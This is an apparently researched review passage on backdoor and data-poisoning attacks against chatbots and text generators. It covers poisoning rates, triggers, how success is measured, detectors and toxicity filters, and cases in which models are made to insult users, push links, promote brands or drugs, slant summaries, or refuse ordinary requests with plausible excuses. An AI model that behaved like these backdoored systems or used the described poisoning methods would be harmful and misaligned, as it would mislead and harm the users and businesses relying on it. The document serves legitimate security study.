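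The table gives BLEU scores against the normal outputs for clean inputs, and against the malicious outputs for triggered inputs.

| Attacked pairs per 100 clean pairs | Translation, clean | Translation, triggered | Dialogue, clean | Dialogue, triggered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 28.78 | 0 | 1.86 | 0 |
| 1 | 28.74 | 90.19 | 1.82 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 28.55 | 98.76 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 28.49 | 99.12 | 1.43 | 2.65 |
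| 50 | 28.31 | 100 | 1.25 | 4.13 |
| 100 | 28.29 | 100 | 1.03 | 5.61 |

With one attacked pair per 100 clean ones, the malicious score was 90.19 in translation and 0.27 in dialogue. The two scores measure different things, so they don't show that the attack worked more than 300 times as well on translation.

In translation, BLEU nearly measured how often the attack succeeded. The malicious sentence had four tokens, so an output could match four tokens in a row only by containing the whole sentence. BLEU understates the success rate because it pools the words of all outputs, so longer outputs count for more. If 99 of 100 outputs were the malicious sentence and the other was an ordinary translation of 20 tokens, BLEU would be a little over 91. A score of 90.19 is therefore consistent with a success rate of almost 99%.

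To score well in dialogue, the model had to match one particular line from a film. The 2,000 triggered test inputs had 1,831 different malicious replies as references, so a model could answer every input with an insult and still score close to 0 if its insults differed from the references. Even the untouched model scored only 1.86 on clean conversations, which makes 1.86 a better baseline for dialogue than 100. Against that baseline, the attack looks quite strong at higher poisoning rates. At 50 attacked pairs per 100 clean ones, the model's malicious replies scored 4.13, more than twice the baseline. The malicious replies may have been easier to predict, since they all drew on one list of offensive words.

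The score rose from 0.27 to 5.61 while the references stayed the same, so the backdoor was probably weaker when only one pair in 101 was malicious. But we can't tell from the scores how much weaker it was. Neither version of the study reports a more useful figure, the share of triggered messages that got an offensive reply.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with less conspicuous triggers. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word, one attacked pair per 100 clean ones produced a malicious score of 87.01 in translation but 0.23 in dialogue.

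The effect on clean inputs is easier to compare, because each model's score can be measured against its own score without the attack. With 50 attacked pairs per 100 clean ones, the translation score fell by less than 2%, from 28.78 to 28.31, while the dialogue score fell by about a third, from 1.86 to 1.25. Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker on a dialogue model must compromise between a strong backdoor and normal behaviour. One possible reason is that a model can learn a single fixed sentence as a simple exception, whereas training on thousands of varied insults in reply to ordinary lines also affects what it learns about conversation in general.

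This drop in score would not protect a real service much. It occurred when a third of all training pairs were malicious, a proportion unlikely in any customer service log. With one attacked pair per 100 clean ones, the dialogue score fell by only 2%. BLEU agrees poorly with human ratings of conversation, so it is also uncertain whether people would have noticed either drop.

### False alarms on dialogue

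The variety of normal replies also makes triggers harder for defenders to detect. Defenders can look for a trigger by changing the input slightly and watching the output. A spam filter, for example, should still label an unwanted advertisement as spam after someone rephrases it. If the label changes, that suggests the original wording contained a trigger that the new wording lacks.

This also works reasonably well for translation. Si and colleagues point out that an English sentence can have several German translations, but these should all have about the same meaning. Sun and colleagues therefore compared outputs with BERTScore, which uses numerical representations of words in context and so depends less on exact wording than BLEU does.

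Dialogue is different because one message can have many acceptable replies with different meanings. Sun and colleagues trained a model on film subtitles and asked it for its name, once with "what's" and once with "what is". It answered "David" to one and "John" to the other. Neither question contained a trigger and both answers were acceptable, but a detector that looks for a large change in the reply's meaning would treat the question as poisoned.

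In a preprint, Fan and colleagues tested a backdoor detector that deleted each word of the input in turn and used BERTScore to measure how much the output changed. Its false alarm rate on clean inputs was 5.7% for the IWSLT translation collection, 11.3% for a larger one called WMT, and 25.0% for dialogue. It identified the trigger word in about 96% and 97% of the attacked inputs in the two translation collections, but in only 67% of the attacked dialogue inputs.

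Another version ignored the output and measured how much the perplexity of the input changed when each word was removed. Its false alarm rate on dialogue was only 4.1%, and it found 79% of the triggers. These results are what we would expect if the varied replies were the main problem. But this version works by finding words that look out of place, so it is unlikely to detect a trigger made of ordinary language.

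### Scoring the message given the reply

For the conference paper, Sun and colleagues developed a detector that uses the outputs but allows them to differ. They trained a second model on clean data with the inputs and outputs swapped. Given a reply $y$, this model estimates the probability $p(x\mid y)$ of the message $x$ that came before it, which they call the backward probability.

The detector rephrases the message $x$ as $\tilde{x}$ and gets a reply to each, $y$ and $\tilde{y}$. It then computes

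$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{|x|}\,\big|\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(\tilde{x}\mid\tilde{y})\big|$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the message. Dividing by the length keeps long messages from getting high scores merely because they contain more tokens. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the detector treats the message as poisoned.

"David" and "John" are different replies, but each makes it likely that someone has just asked for a name. Suppose the backward probabilities, meaning the probabilities of the question given each reply, are 0.02 and 0.015. Their logarithms differ by about 0.29, and dividing by the question's five tokens gives a score of about 0.06. Now suppose the question contains a trigger and the model replies with an insult. The insult could follow almost any message, so the probability of this particular question might be only 0.00001. If rephrasing removes the trigger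 and the model answers "John", with a backward probability of 0.02, the score is about 1.5, or 26 times as high.

The conference paper compares the detectors on several attacks. The clearest comparison between translation and dialogue uses a "triggerless" attack, which adds nothing to the input. Its poisoned examples are normal sentences close in meaning to the message the attacker wants to affect. Each cell gives the false alarm rate, then the detection rate.

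| Detector | IWSLT translation | WMT translation | Dialogue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deletes words, compares outputs | 44%, 52% | 28%, 65% | 34%, 68% |
| Rephrases, compares outputs | 23%, 78% | 19%, 82% | 25%, 80% |
| Compares backward probabilities | 12%, 88% | 4%, 93% | 5%, 93% |

On dialogue, using backward probabilities reduced false alarms from 25% to 5% and caught more attacks. The improvement may not come from handling varied replies better. The detector that rephrases and compares outputs had nearly as many false alarms on translation as on dialogue, and the new method helped almost as much on WMT, where one-to-many replies should not be a problem. The new method seems to be a better detector in general. The preprint's results are stronger evidence that varied replies cause false alarms.

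Sun and colleagues report that the new detector did even better on dialogue when the trigger was a sentence structure. It found 97% of these attacks and raised false alarms on 2% of clean inputs.

The 97% should be read with care because another figure for the same attack is odd. The paper says that ONION, an existing detector that looks for out-of-place words, cannot defend well against sentence-structure attacks, yet the table shows that it found 94% of them on dialogue and only 58% on translation. If this part of the table contains a mistake, the new detector's result may also be affected.

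A false alarm rate of 5% would also be a problem in a large service. Fin handles almost two million issues a week, so that rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms a week. If only a few messages contained a trigger, nearly all the alarms would be false.

The method can miss attacks on reply services because it depends on the malicious reply fitting the message badly. The garden centre's chatbot gives the man with the sundial his correct delivery time before it mentions penguins, so his question remains quite probable given the reply. A recommendation for the wrong hose would fit even better. The method also depends on rephrasing to remove the trigger. A rephrased message about sundials is still about sundials, so both replies would mention penguins and the score would stay low. Later detectors avoid rephrasing. For example, *CleanGen* (Li et al., 2025) compares a model's token probabilities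 with those of a second model.

### Keywords, toxicity classifiers and model judges

Most researchers who study backdoors in text generators now try to count successes directly by deciding whether each output is one the attacker wanted.

Measuring whether the attack worked is simple if the attacker wants a fixed text. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes two measures, exact match and "contain". Exact match requires the whole output to equal the target text, while "contain" only requires the target to appear somewhere in the output. For the penguin backdoor, exact match would be useless because every reply also answers a different question. Searching for "penguins" would work better, but it would miss a remark about flightless birds and wrongly count a truthful answer about penguin-shaped garden ornaments.

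Fan and colleagues' data contain a mistake of this kind. In one of the malicious replies they print, a character appears to be offering someone a cigarette. The reply was included because it uses a British slang word for a cigarette that the hate-speech dictionary lists as a slur.

Toxicity classifiers assess more than single words. Sheng and colleagues report that studies of language modelling often measure an attack's success rate as the share of responses that contain toxic language. The score then depends on another model, which may miss some toxic language, and it doesn't measure harm done in polite language. A backdoor that slants product advice would score 0. Old measurements can also become impossible to repeat when a classifier is withdrawn. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition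 Period*.

Researchers increasingly use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), the judge model labels each response to a triggered request yes or no according to written rules. Detailed harmful content counts as a success even after a short disclaimer, while a response that promises to help but contains nothing useful counts as a failure. A keyword search could mistake the disclaimer for a refusal and the promise for compliance.

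Judges make mistakes too, and these do not simply average out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how they distort the result. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$E(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

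In their example, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of the outputs from each correctly. The measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. For instance, it could count 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second.

The problem is worse when successes are rare. If a backdoor works on 1% of triggered messages, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly accepts 5% of failures, the measured rate will be about 6%. Nearly all the apparent successes will be errors. If researchers have checked the judge against human decisions and know both rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true one:

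$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies of jailbreaks rarely report how well the judge performs on each system. The formula applies equally to backdoors.

Researchers also need to measure how often clean inputs trigger a backdoor by accident. In a classifier, these accidents lower accuracy on clean inputs, so the usual test detects them. In a text generator, a few strange replies may hardly affect the average quality score. *BadLingual* (2025) therefore measures the share of clean inputs that trigger the backdoor and calls it the false rejection rate. Sheng and colleagues use the same name for the share of clean inputs that a detector wrongly flags, so readers need to check which meaning a study uses.

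Finally, the chance of getting a harmful output from a text generator depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt produces one with probability $p$, the probability of getting at least one in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined used 392 attempts, which would turn a 1% chance per attempt into a 98% chance overall. They also tested Meta's Llama 2 on 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak. Earlier researchers had reported that the model complied with 31% of them when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each request, at a setting that makes the output more random, and found at least one success for 83%.

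The rate for a single attempt is the relevant one for a customer who writes to the garden centre once, but a prankster who only wants a screenshot can resend the same message until the chatbot mentions penguins.

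## Experiments on chatbots that give offensive or preset replies

Chatbots have proved harder to backdoor than classifiers when the attacker wants varied abusive replies, but about as easy when the attacker wants one fixed sentence. The main evidence on abusive replies comes from *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023), which counted how many messages got an abusive reply instead of using BLEU.

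### Two chatbots that learned from their users

Weeks and colleagues studied chatbots whose operators keep retraining them on recent conversations, as Microsoft did with Tay. Developers use the user's lines as examples of good replies and the chatbot's own lines only as context, because a chatbot that learned from its own lines would reinforce its mistakes. Training on the user's lines also helps an attacker who controls only one side of the conversation, since the chatbot may learn to say anything he types.

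The garden centre's chatbot would probably not learn this way. It has to sound like the business, not the customers, so its developer would train it on the service's side of the logs. The experiment therefore applies most directly to companion chatbots and social media bots, which are meant to talk like people.

The researchers built the first of their two chatbots, DD-BART, by fine-tuning a language model with 140 million parameters on 13,118 everyday conversations from websites for people learning English. The second was a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 400 million parameters, which Facebook had trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality.

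The researchers used other chatbots in place of human users because experiments with people would have been expensive and ethically questionable. Each of the two tested chatbots held 24,000 ten-turn conversations, and in some of them an automated attacker wrote some of the user's messages. For each poisoning rate, the researchers retrained each chatbot five times on different random halves of these conversations and averaged the results.

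The poisoning rate here is the share of conversations in which the attacker planted at least one abusive line. In those conversations, 40% of the attacker's turns were abusive. At a 10% poisoning rate, therefore, roughly 4% of the training examples trained the chatbot to give an abusive reply.

Weeks and colleagues measured the result with the response toxicity rate:

$$\text{RTR}=100\times\frac{\text{number of replies that a classifier labels toxic}}{\text{number of messages sent}}$$

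The share of offensive replies to messages with the trigger is the attack success rate, and the same share for clean messages measures how often people who never used the trigger still receive abuse.

On a test set of Wikipedia comments, 95.8% of the comments the classifier labelled toxic were toxic, but it found only 65.9% of the toxic ones. The researchers chose this balance because they preferred to underestimate the attack. The underestimate was probably small for the planted abuse, since the classifier detected about 97% of the abusive lines in DD-BART's training data. The attacker's lines came from a model trained on Reddit comments that the same classifier had rated extremely toxic, so they were the kind of abuse it detected best.

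### Varied and repetitive abuse

The attacker used two kinds of poison: varied abuse that fitted the conversation, and more repetitive text in which many lines shared long stretches of wording. The table gives the response toxicity rate for triggered messages, in percent.

| Poisoned conversations | DD-BART, varied | DD-BART, repetitive | BlenderBot, varied | BlenderBot, repetitive |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
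| 1% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 7.44 |
| 5% | 48.80 | 68.34 | 8.06 | 28.40 |
| 10% | 74.82 | 81.56 | 6.48 | 70.58 |
| 30% | 89.62 | 97.02 | 2.18 | 99.50 |

A person talking to the poisoned DD-BART about her weekend might happen to use the trigger word and get an insult. Because the varied abuse was written to suit the conversation, she could easily think she had provoked it. The chatbots also take the last three turns as input, so the trigger would still be included when they generate the next reply, and the rudeness might continue.

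Weeks and colleagues contrast their results at a 10% poisoning rate with earlier work on text classifiers, in which the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time at the same rate. Part of the gap may come from how the rates are calculated. Studies of classifiers normally count training examples, and only about 4% of the examples here contained an abusive reply. The chatbot attacker also had less control, because they could not edit the training data directly.

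Most of the gap probably arises, though, because DD-BART had to learn varied replies instead of a single label, and these replies contradicted nearly everything in its earlier training. The table supports this explanation. Repetitive abuse worked better than varied abuse on DD-BART at every poisoning rate, and with 30% of conversations poisoned, repetitive abuse brought both chatbots close to the figure for classifiers.

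Results varied a good deal between the five trials, which matters because a real attacker gets only one trial for each release of the model. At 10%, the standard deviation for repetitive abuse was about 15 percentage points on both chatbots, so the difference between 81.56% and 74.82% on DD-BART could be due to chance. For BlenderBot at 1%, the average was 7.44% and the standard deviation was 11.11 points, so the backdoor worked fairly well in one or two trials and hardly at all in the others.

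### Why BlenderBot resisted

Varied abuse barely worked on BlenderBot, even in larger amounts. The researchers suspect that its training on empathetic and engaging conversations protected it. This is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of that training because BlenderBot was also almost three times as large as DD-BART, talked to a different simulated user and was retrained with different settings. Its resistance didn't extend to repetitive abuse, which eventually produced the most reliable backdoor in the table.

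Some members of the same group studied the question again with a larger model. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chatbots on data in which 30% of the examples had offensive replies, without planting a trigger. The chatbots still gave almost no toxic replies to ordinary messages, but they often replied abusively to abusive messages, so an abusive message worked much like a trigger.

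| Chatbot | Toxic replies to toxic messages, clean training | Toxic replies to toxic messages, poisoned training |
|---|---:|---:|
| BlenderBot, 400 million parameters | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| BART, 140 million | 2.5% | 22.8% |
| Llama-2-Chat, 7 billion | 8.8% | 50.8% |

BlenderBot was again the most resistant. Llama-2-Chat was the least resistant, although it was more than 17 times as large and Meta had given it extensive safety training. Neither size nor general safety training can therefore explain BlenderBot's resistance, and the result is evidence against the hope that size makes models safe. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far smaller than a model such as Apex.

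BlenderBot had resisted learning insults, but it did much less well in a second test, in which 10% of the examples had subtler faults. The replies in these examples agreed with an abusive remark, expressed a stereotype or ignored signs that the user was in distress. A user who hinted at self-harm, for example, might get a cheerful change of subject. BlenderBot then gave toxic replies to 69.9% of the test messages, compared with 59.6% for Llama-2-Chat.

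Weeks and colleagues also tried poisoning without a trigger, and their results suggest that this works better than a backdoor when an attacker can poison only a few conversations. When they poisoned 1% of the conversations, the backdoor in DD-BART worked at most 0.38% of the time. Poisoning at the same rate without a trigger made DD-BART answer up to 13.78% of abusive messages with abuse, compared with 0.64% before the attack, so the people most likely to be insulted would be those who were already angry.

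### What an operator would notice first

To apply the experimental rates to an imaginary service, suppose an operator runs DD-BART after an attacker has poisoned 10% of the conversations with varied abuse. The service receives 10,000 messages in a day, and 10 of them contain the trigger.

At a rate of 74.82%, 7 or 8 of the 10 triggered messages would get a toxic reply. The response toxicity rate for clean inputs was 1.30%, up from 0% before the attack, so about 130 of the other 9,990 messages would get one too. The operator would go from no abusive replies to about 137 in a day, and only about one in 18 of them would be a reply to a triggered message.

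The operator would therefore notice the spillover first. If, in one day, the chatbot insulted 130 people who had said nothing unusual, the operator would probably switch it off before anyone worked out what the trigger was. This backdoor fails the second condition of success, normal behaviour on clean inputs.

The attacker's choice of poison makes a large difference. The table applies the same calculation to all four combinations at 10%.

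| Chatbot and poison | Toxic replies to 10 triggered messages | Toxic replies to 9,990 clean messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| DD-BART, varied | 7.5 | 130 |
| DD-BART, repetitive | 8.2 | 16 |
| BlenderBot, varied | 0.6 | 34 |
| BlenderBot, repetitive | 7.1 | 56 |

On DD-BART, repetitive abuse reduced the spillover from 130 replies to 16 and worked at least as well on the triggered messages. This fits the idea that uniform replies are easier to learn as an exception. On BlenderBot, however, the spillover was larger with repetitive abuse, but the difference was small compared with the variation between trials.

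The result also depends on how common the trigger is. If $s$ is the share of messages that contain it, triggered insults outnumber the others on DD-BART with varied abuse when

$$0.7482\,s>0.0130\,(1-s)$$

This happens when $s$ is above about 1.7%, or 171 messages in 10,000. An attacker could reach that share by choosing a popular topic as the trigger, but well over a hundred people a day would then receive insults.

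These numbers are rough. The 1.30% figure had a standard deviation of 0.60 percentage points, which alone gives a range of about 70 to 190 abusive replies. The clean test messages came from a collection of small talk, and a real service would receive different messages. Tests with simulated users also can't measure how many people would complain, take a screenshot or leave.

Weeks and colleagues also scored the chatbots with two automatic measures of conversation quality. At this poisoning rate, both scores for DD-BART stayed within one point of their values without an attack. An operator who watched only such averages might miss all 137 insults, and would at least need to look at complaints or individual replies to notice them.

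### Toxicity filters

Abuse is the easiest kind of planted reply to filter out. Weeks and colleagues tested toxicity filters on chatbots with 30% of training conversations poisoned. Removing toxic examples before training cut the success rate of varied abuse on DD-BART from 89.62% to 0.02%, and that of repetitive abuse on BlenderBot from 99.50% to 0.02%. Spillover on DD-BART fell from 3.28% to 0.06%.

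The researchers explain that a filter can do this without finding every poisoned example, because it only has to remove enough of them to break the link between the trigger and the abuse. Poisoning without a trigger was harder to stop, because the chatbot could still learn to be abusive from even a small remainder of abusive examples.

The 0.02% figures may be too low because the researchers used the same classifier to filter the training data and to judge the replies, so it could miss the same forms of abuse in both. They also tried Google's Perspective API as a filter, at a stricter setting than recommended, and success rates fell to 0.72% on DD-BART and 0.04% on BlenderBot. These low rates are stronger evidence that filtering worked, since this filter came from a different developer. The filters were less effective against an attacker who expected them.

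### One preset sentence

A toxicity filter can't detect a backdoor that always produces the same polite sentence. In 2024, Chen, Ivanov and colleagues described such a backdoor in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*. It made a chatbot reply with a sentence inviting the user to visit a web address. They poisoned 2% of the same collection of 13,118 conversations that Weeks and colleagues had used to build DD-BART. The attack success rate was at least 96% on four chatbot models.

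The researchers also ran two poisoned chatbots on the messaging service Telegram and talked to them. The conversation was normal before and after a planted sentence that told the user to visit a website, so a user might take it for a slightly abrupt suggestion.

The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues counted a whole conversation as a success if any reply in it contained the preset sentence. In the version of the attack that gave the best results, the trigger was in every message from the user. If each of five replies had an independent 48% chance of containing the sentence, the chance of seeing it at least once would be

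$$1-(1-0.48)^5\approx 0.96$$

The published success rate is consistent with a true rate of 48% per reply, though the true rate could be much higher. Weeks and colleagues counted each message separately, so their 74.82% can't be compared directly with this 96%.

Results were less stable when only one message contained the trigger. The average success rate on the main model was 97.4% with one group of six triggers but 83.0% with another, and the worst single trigger reached only 57.5%. An older type of attack, which used a whole generated sentence as the trigger, had worked well in machine translation but never succeeded in this dialogue test. The chatbot's system prompt could also interfere with another older attack, which then often failed when the trigger was present and produced the planted reply when it was absent.

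Even so, Chen and colleagues needed only about 260 poisoned conversations, if 2% refers to the full collection. The mathematics of training helps to explain why a preset reply is easier to plant than varied abuse. Suppose the poisoned examples contain $k$ different replies, all equally common and none of them predictable from the message. The best a model can do is to give each reply a probability of $1/k$, so the average log-probability of the planted replies can't be higher than

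$$\log\frac{1}{k}=-\log k$$

For a single preset reply, $k$ is 1 and the limit is 0, which means that the model can learn to predict the reply with certainty. For 200 different insults, the limit is about −5.3, which shows how much less consistent the poisoned examples are. Every example with a preset reply changes the parameters in favour of the same few tokens, whereas examples of varied abuse may have little in common except their tone. The limit does not cap the attack success rate, since any insult serves the attacker's purpose.

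Repetition adds to this. Chen and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, so the same planted sentence followed the trigger nearly 800 times during training. Each insult in a varied set would appear only a few times.

The two studies are not directly comparable because they gave the attacker different abilities. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could supply complete conversations, including the chatbot's replies, whereas Weeks and colleagues let the attacker write only the user's lines. The best evidence that uniform replies are easier to plant is therefore still the BlenderBot result, where repetitive abuse succeeded 70.58% of the time and varied abuse 6.48%, with the same number of poisoned conversations.

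Developers can look for preset replies by searching the training data for sentences that occur suspiciously often. This is harder in customer service, where greetings, apologies and return policies also occur thousands of times. An unfamiliar web address would still stand out, but praise for a product might not. Chen and colleagues found that a sentence calling a certain car the best was about as easy to plant as the link.

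It is unclear how often their chatbots sent the link to people who had not used the trigger. The researchers judged normal behaviour by perplexity, which was 4.07 without the attack and averaged between 4.06 and 4.12 with it. Such an average can hide occasional links sent without the trigger, so their results can't replace the DD-BART figures in the operator's example.

Their models were also very small, with 125 million to 350 million parameters, and they acknowledge that this leaves a large gap between the experiment and real services. The everyday conversations they used for training don't resemble customer service logs either.

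### Larger models and longer conversations

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, planted a preset reply in four open models with between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The trigger was the length of the conversation, so the user did not have to type a particular word. On average, the preset reply appeared in 98.10% of the turns where the attacker wanted it and was absent from 99.96% of the others.

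A user would get several good answers and then, late in the conversation, the same irrelevant sentence in response to everything she wrote. Someone with a quick question would never see it, nor would a tester who tried hundreds of short conversations.

Lu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had tampered with the training software rather than the data, which allowed him to reward the planted reply in the right turns and punish it in all others. The result is therefore little evidence of how many conversations a prankster would have to plant. But it shows that models of this size can learn a preset reply very reliably, so small model size was not the only reason the attacks in earlier studies worked.

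The backdoor was less reliable on unfamiliar conversations. Lu and colleagues had trained and tested it on conversations from one collection, many of them made by joining shorter ones together. On two other collections, the success rate fell to 91.73%, and the preset reply appeared in 1.05% of the turns where it should not have. In the operator's example, that would be about 105 strange replies for every 10,000 ordinary turns, close to the spillover from DD-BART. Tests on data that resembles the training data can make a backdoor look better hidden than it would be in use.

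In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (October 2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested a backdoor that depends on an earlier part of the conversation and makes the model answer harmful requests. They reported success rates of 84% to 100% on four models with 5% of the training examples poisoned. They tested only two-turn conversations, so the results don't show whether the effect would last through a longer exchange. The person who sees the harmful answer is also the one who asked for it, so this backdoor is less of a danger to a business's customers than one that produces insults or false links.

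An attacker may also want to influence a conversation over several replies. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, studied this in chatbots for psychological counselling. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters on two collections of Chinese counselling dialogues. The trigger was an expression of distress that a user might naturally write. In their scenario, two people who contributed training dialogues worked together to control both sides of the conversation, one as the client and the other as the counsellor.

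Chatbots trained on data that included 500 poisoned dialogues recommended a particular antidepressant in their next reply after the trigger in 82% to 92% of the tests. A person who had just described her despair would see a sympathetic answer that named a drug. Xia and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.52% to 0.58% of individual replies, but the poisoned dialogues made up about 10% of all dialogues in one training set and 17% in the other.

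A slower version of the attack was less reliable. The chatbot was supposed to comfort the user first, then bring up treatment, and name a drug only in the third reply. All three steps succeeded in 57% to 66% of the tests. Some loss is expected when every step has to work. If each step succeeded 85% of the time, for instance, all three would succeed in $0.85^3$, or about 61%, of conversations.

Xia and colleagues also let the conversation run freely for 15 replies after the trigger, and between 75% and 93% of those replies steered the user towards professional help, therapy or medication. This figure overstates the backdoor's effect, because a counselling chatbot often has good reason to suggest professional help. When the researchers gave the same conversations to models without the backdoor, 43% to 67% of the replies did the same. The backdoor therefore added between 8 and 50 percentage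 points, depending on the model and the training data.

The difference was usually largest in the first few replies. For one model, it averaged 56 points over the first three and 5 points over the last five. Once treatment had come up, the model without the backdoor also tended to stay on the subject. The backdoor seems to be needed mainly to introduce the topic, after which ordinary conversational habits largely keep it going. This would make the attack hard to recognise in a log, because an untampered chatbot might also have written most of the later replies.

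Language models played the users in these conversations. The researchers made some of these simulated users hesitant or resistant to advice, and the backdoor still had an effect. But a simulated user always stays for all 15 replies. A person in distress might close the window at the first mention of medication, or might look for the drug straight away. The experiment doesn't show how often either would happen.

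## Experiments on slanted, promotional or unhelpful replies, and whether readers notice

A backdoor is much harder for a customer to notice when it makes a chatbot give a polite, relevant reply that serves the attacker than when it produces an insult. Suppose an attacker has put such a backdoor in a garden centre's chatbot, triggered by any question about hoses made by a firm called Wexcombe.

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether the Wexcombe hose comes in a 30-metre length and can stay outside all winter. A normal reply would say that it comes in that length and can stay outside if she drains it before the first frost. With a backdoor for offensive replies, the chatbot might call her an idiot. With a backdoor for slanted replies, it would confirm the length, then mention that the hose stiffens in the cold and that many gardeners prefer a rival make. The attacker could also make the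 chatbot refuse without cause, in which case it would say that it can't advise her because it can't see her garden, and suggest that she ask a professional.

The insult would probably end up on social media. The customer might thank the chatbot for the slanted reply and buy the other hose, and she might take the refusal as a sign that chatbots know little about hoses.

### Choosing among acceptable answers

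A news article has many acceptable summaries, so a backdoored model can write a flattering one without making a mistake, whereas a backdoored classifier has to give a wrong label to help the attacker because each input has only one right label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, used this difference to build a backdoor they called spinning.

They wanted a model that summarised articles accurately but put a chosen slant on any article that mentioned a certain name. A preset sentence could not do this, since every article needs its own summary. During training, they therefore had a second model rate the sentiment of the summaries, and adjusted the first model to minimise

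$$\ell=\alpha L_{\text{task}}(x)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{slant}}(x')+\frac{1}{c}\Big[\alpha L_{\text{task}}(x')+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{opposite}}(x)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a clean article and $x'$ is one with the trigger. $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the output is from a normal summary, $L_{\text{slant}}$ how far it is from the attacker's sentiment, and $L_{\text{opposite}}$ how far it is from the opposite sentiment. The weight $\alpha$ balances accuracy against slant. The terms in brackets keep triggered summaries accurate and stop the slant from spreading to clean ones. The constant $c$, which was 4 for summaries, makes these terms count for less.

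The main experiment used 204,045 BBC articles and a model with 140 million parameters. A sentiment classifier rated 41.2% of the original model's summaries as positive. After the attack, it rated 65.3% of summaries as positive when the trigger was present and 40.3% when it was absent. ROUGE-1, a measure of the words that a summary shares with one written by a person, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2.

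The effect depended heavily on the material being summarized. The share of positive summaries rose from 52.3% to 75.8% for short chat conversations, but by only 2.5 percentage points for articles from 38 news publishers.

GPT-2, which wrote freely instead of summarising, took on a much stronger slant. Its share of positive outputs rose from 48.3% to 94.4%. A reader might well have noticed, since one passage about a lion used "fantastic" three times in four sentences. On clean inputs, the positive share fell to 34.8%, presumably because the last term of the formula pushes clean outputs towards the opposite sentiment. An operator could have seen that drop by comparing the model with an earlier version, even without knowing the trigger.

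Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov controlled the training procedure in this experiment, but a prankster who can only add conversations to the garden centre's logs cannot put a second model into the training. Two studies from 2023 tested whether slanted examples alone would be enough.

### Brand mentions and needless refusals

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters on 52,000 instructions and answers. They replaced the answers in 1% to 10% of these examples with ones that mentioned McDonald's. They then gave the models 15,011 instructions written by people and counted the answers that named the company.

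The number of replies naming the company rose with the poisoning rate, and larger models learned to name it more readily. Newer models may be less susceptible, because Llama 2 named the company less often than two older models of similar size when the poisoning rate was 5% or lower. It was easier to make models name an invented brand than a real one.

Shu and colleagues counted any mention of McDonald's as a success, so their figures measure how often the brand came up rather than how well the model promoted it. Some answers did promote the brand, such as one that put McDonald's first in a list of famous Swedish companies. But when asked for an unpopular opinion, the same model said that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain, and this also counted as a success.

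Researchers trained other models to refuse ordinary requests and give a plausible reason. When asked how to repair a broken air conditioner, one model replied that it had no access to the appliance and recommended a professional. A customer would probably take this for caution. The same model gave a less convincing reason when asked to name the largest US state, saying it could not do so without access to current information.

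Copying a single stock refusal into all the poisoned examples worked badly. As the poisoning rate rose, the models gave fewer refusals with reasons, and their answers became less like normal ones. MAUVE measures how closely a model's answers resemble reference answers overall, with a maximum score of 1. At a 10% poisoning rate, the largest model's score fell from 0.81 to 0.59, but it was 0.80 when each refusal fitted its question. Uniform replies had been easier to plant in the chatbot experiments, but here they were also easier to detect.

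None of these models had a trigger. They mentioned the brand or refused requests on any subject, so anyone who tried a few dozen ordinary questions could have found the fault. The study shows that planted behavior can look natural, but it doesn't show that an attacker can keep it hidden.

### Slant on one subject

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) uses a topic as the trigger for slanted replies. When anyone asks about that topic, the model answers as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the question, which is why the attack is called virtual prompt injection.

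To make each backdoored model, researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples, 520 of which were answers slanted in one direction on one topic. ChatGPT then judged the sentiment of the model's answers to 200 new questions on that topic. The table shows the share of answers with the sentiment the attacker wanted.

| Topic | Negative, clean model | Negative, backdoored | Positive, clean model | Positive, backdoored |
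|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 35.5% | 73.0% |

Yan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI was the easiest target for negative slant because it was a recent subject and the model's pretraining data contained little about it. This agrees with the result for the invented brand. If the same holds for products, a small new hose maker would be easier to harm than a famous one.

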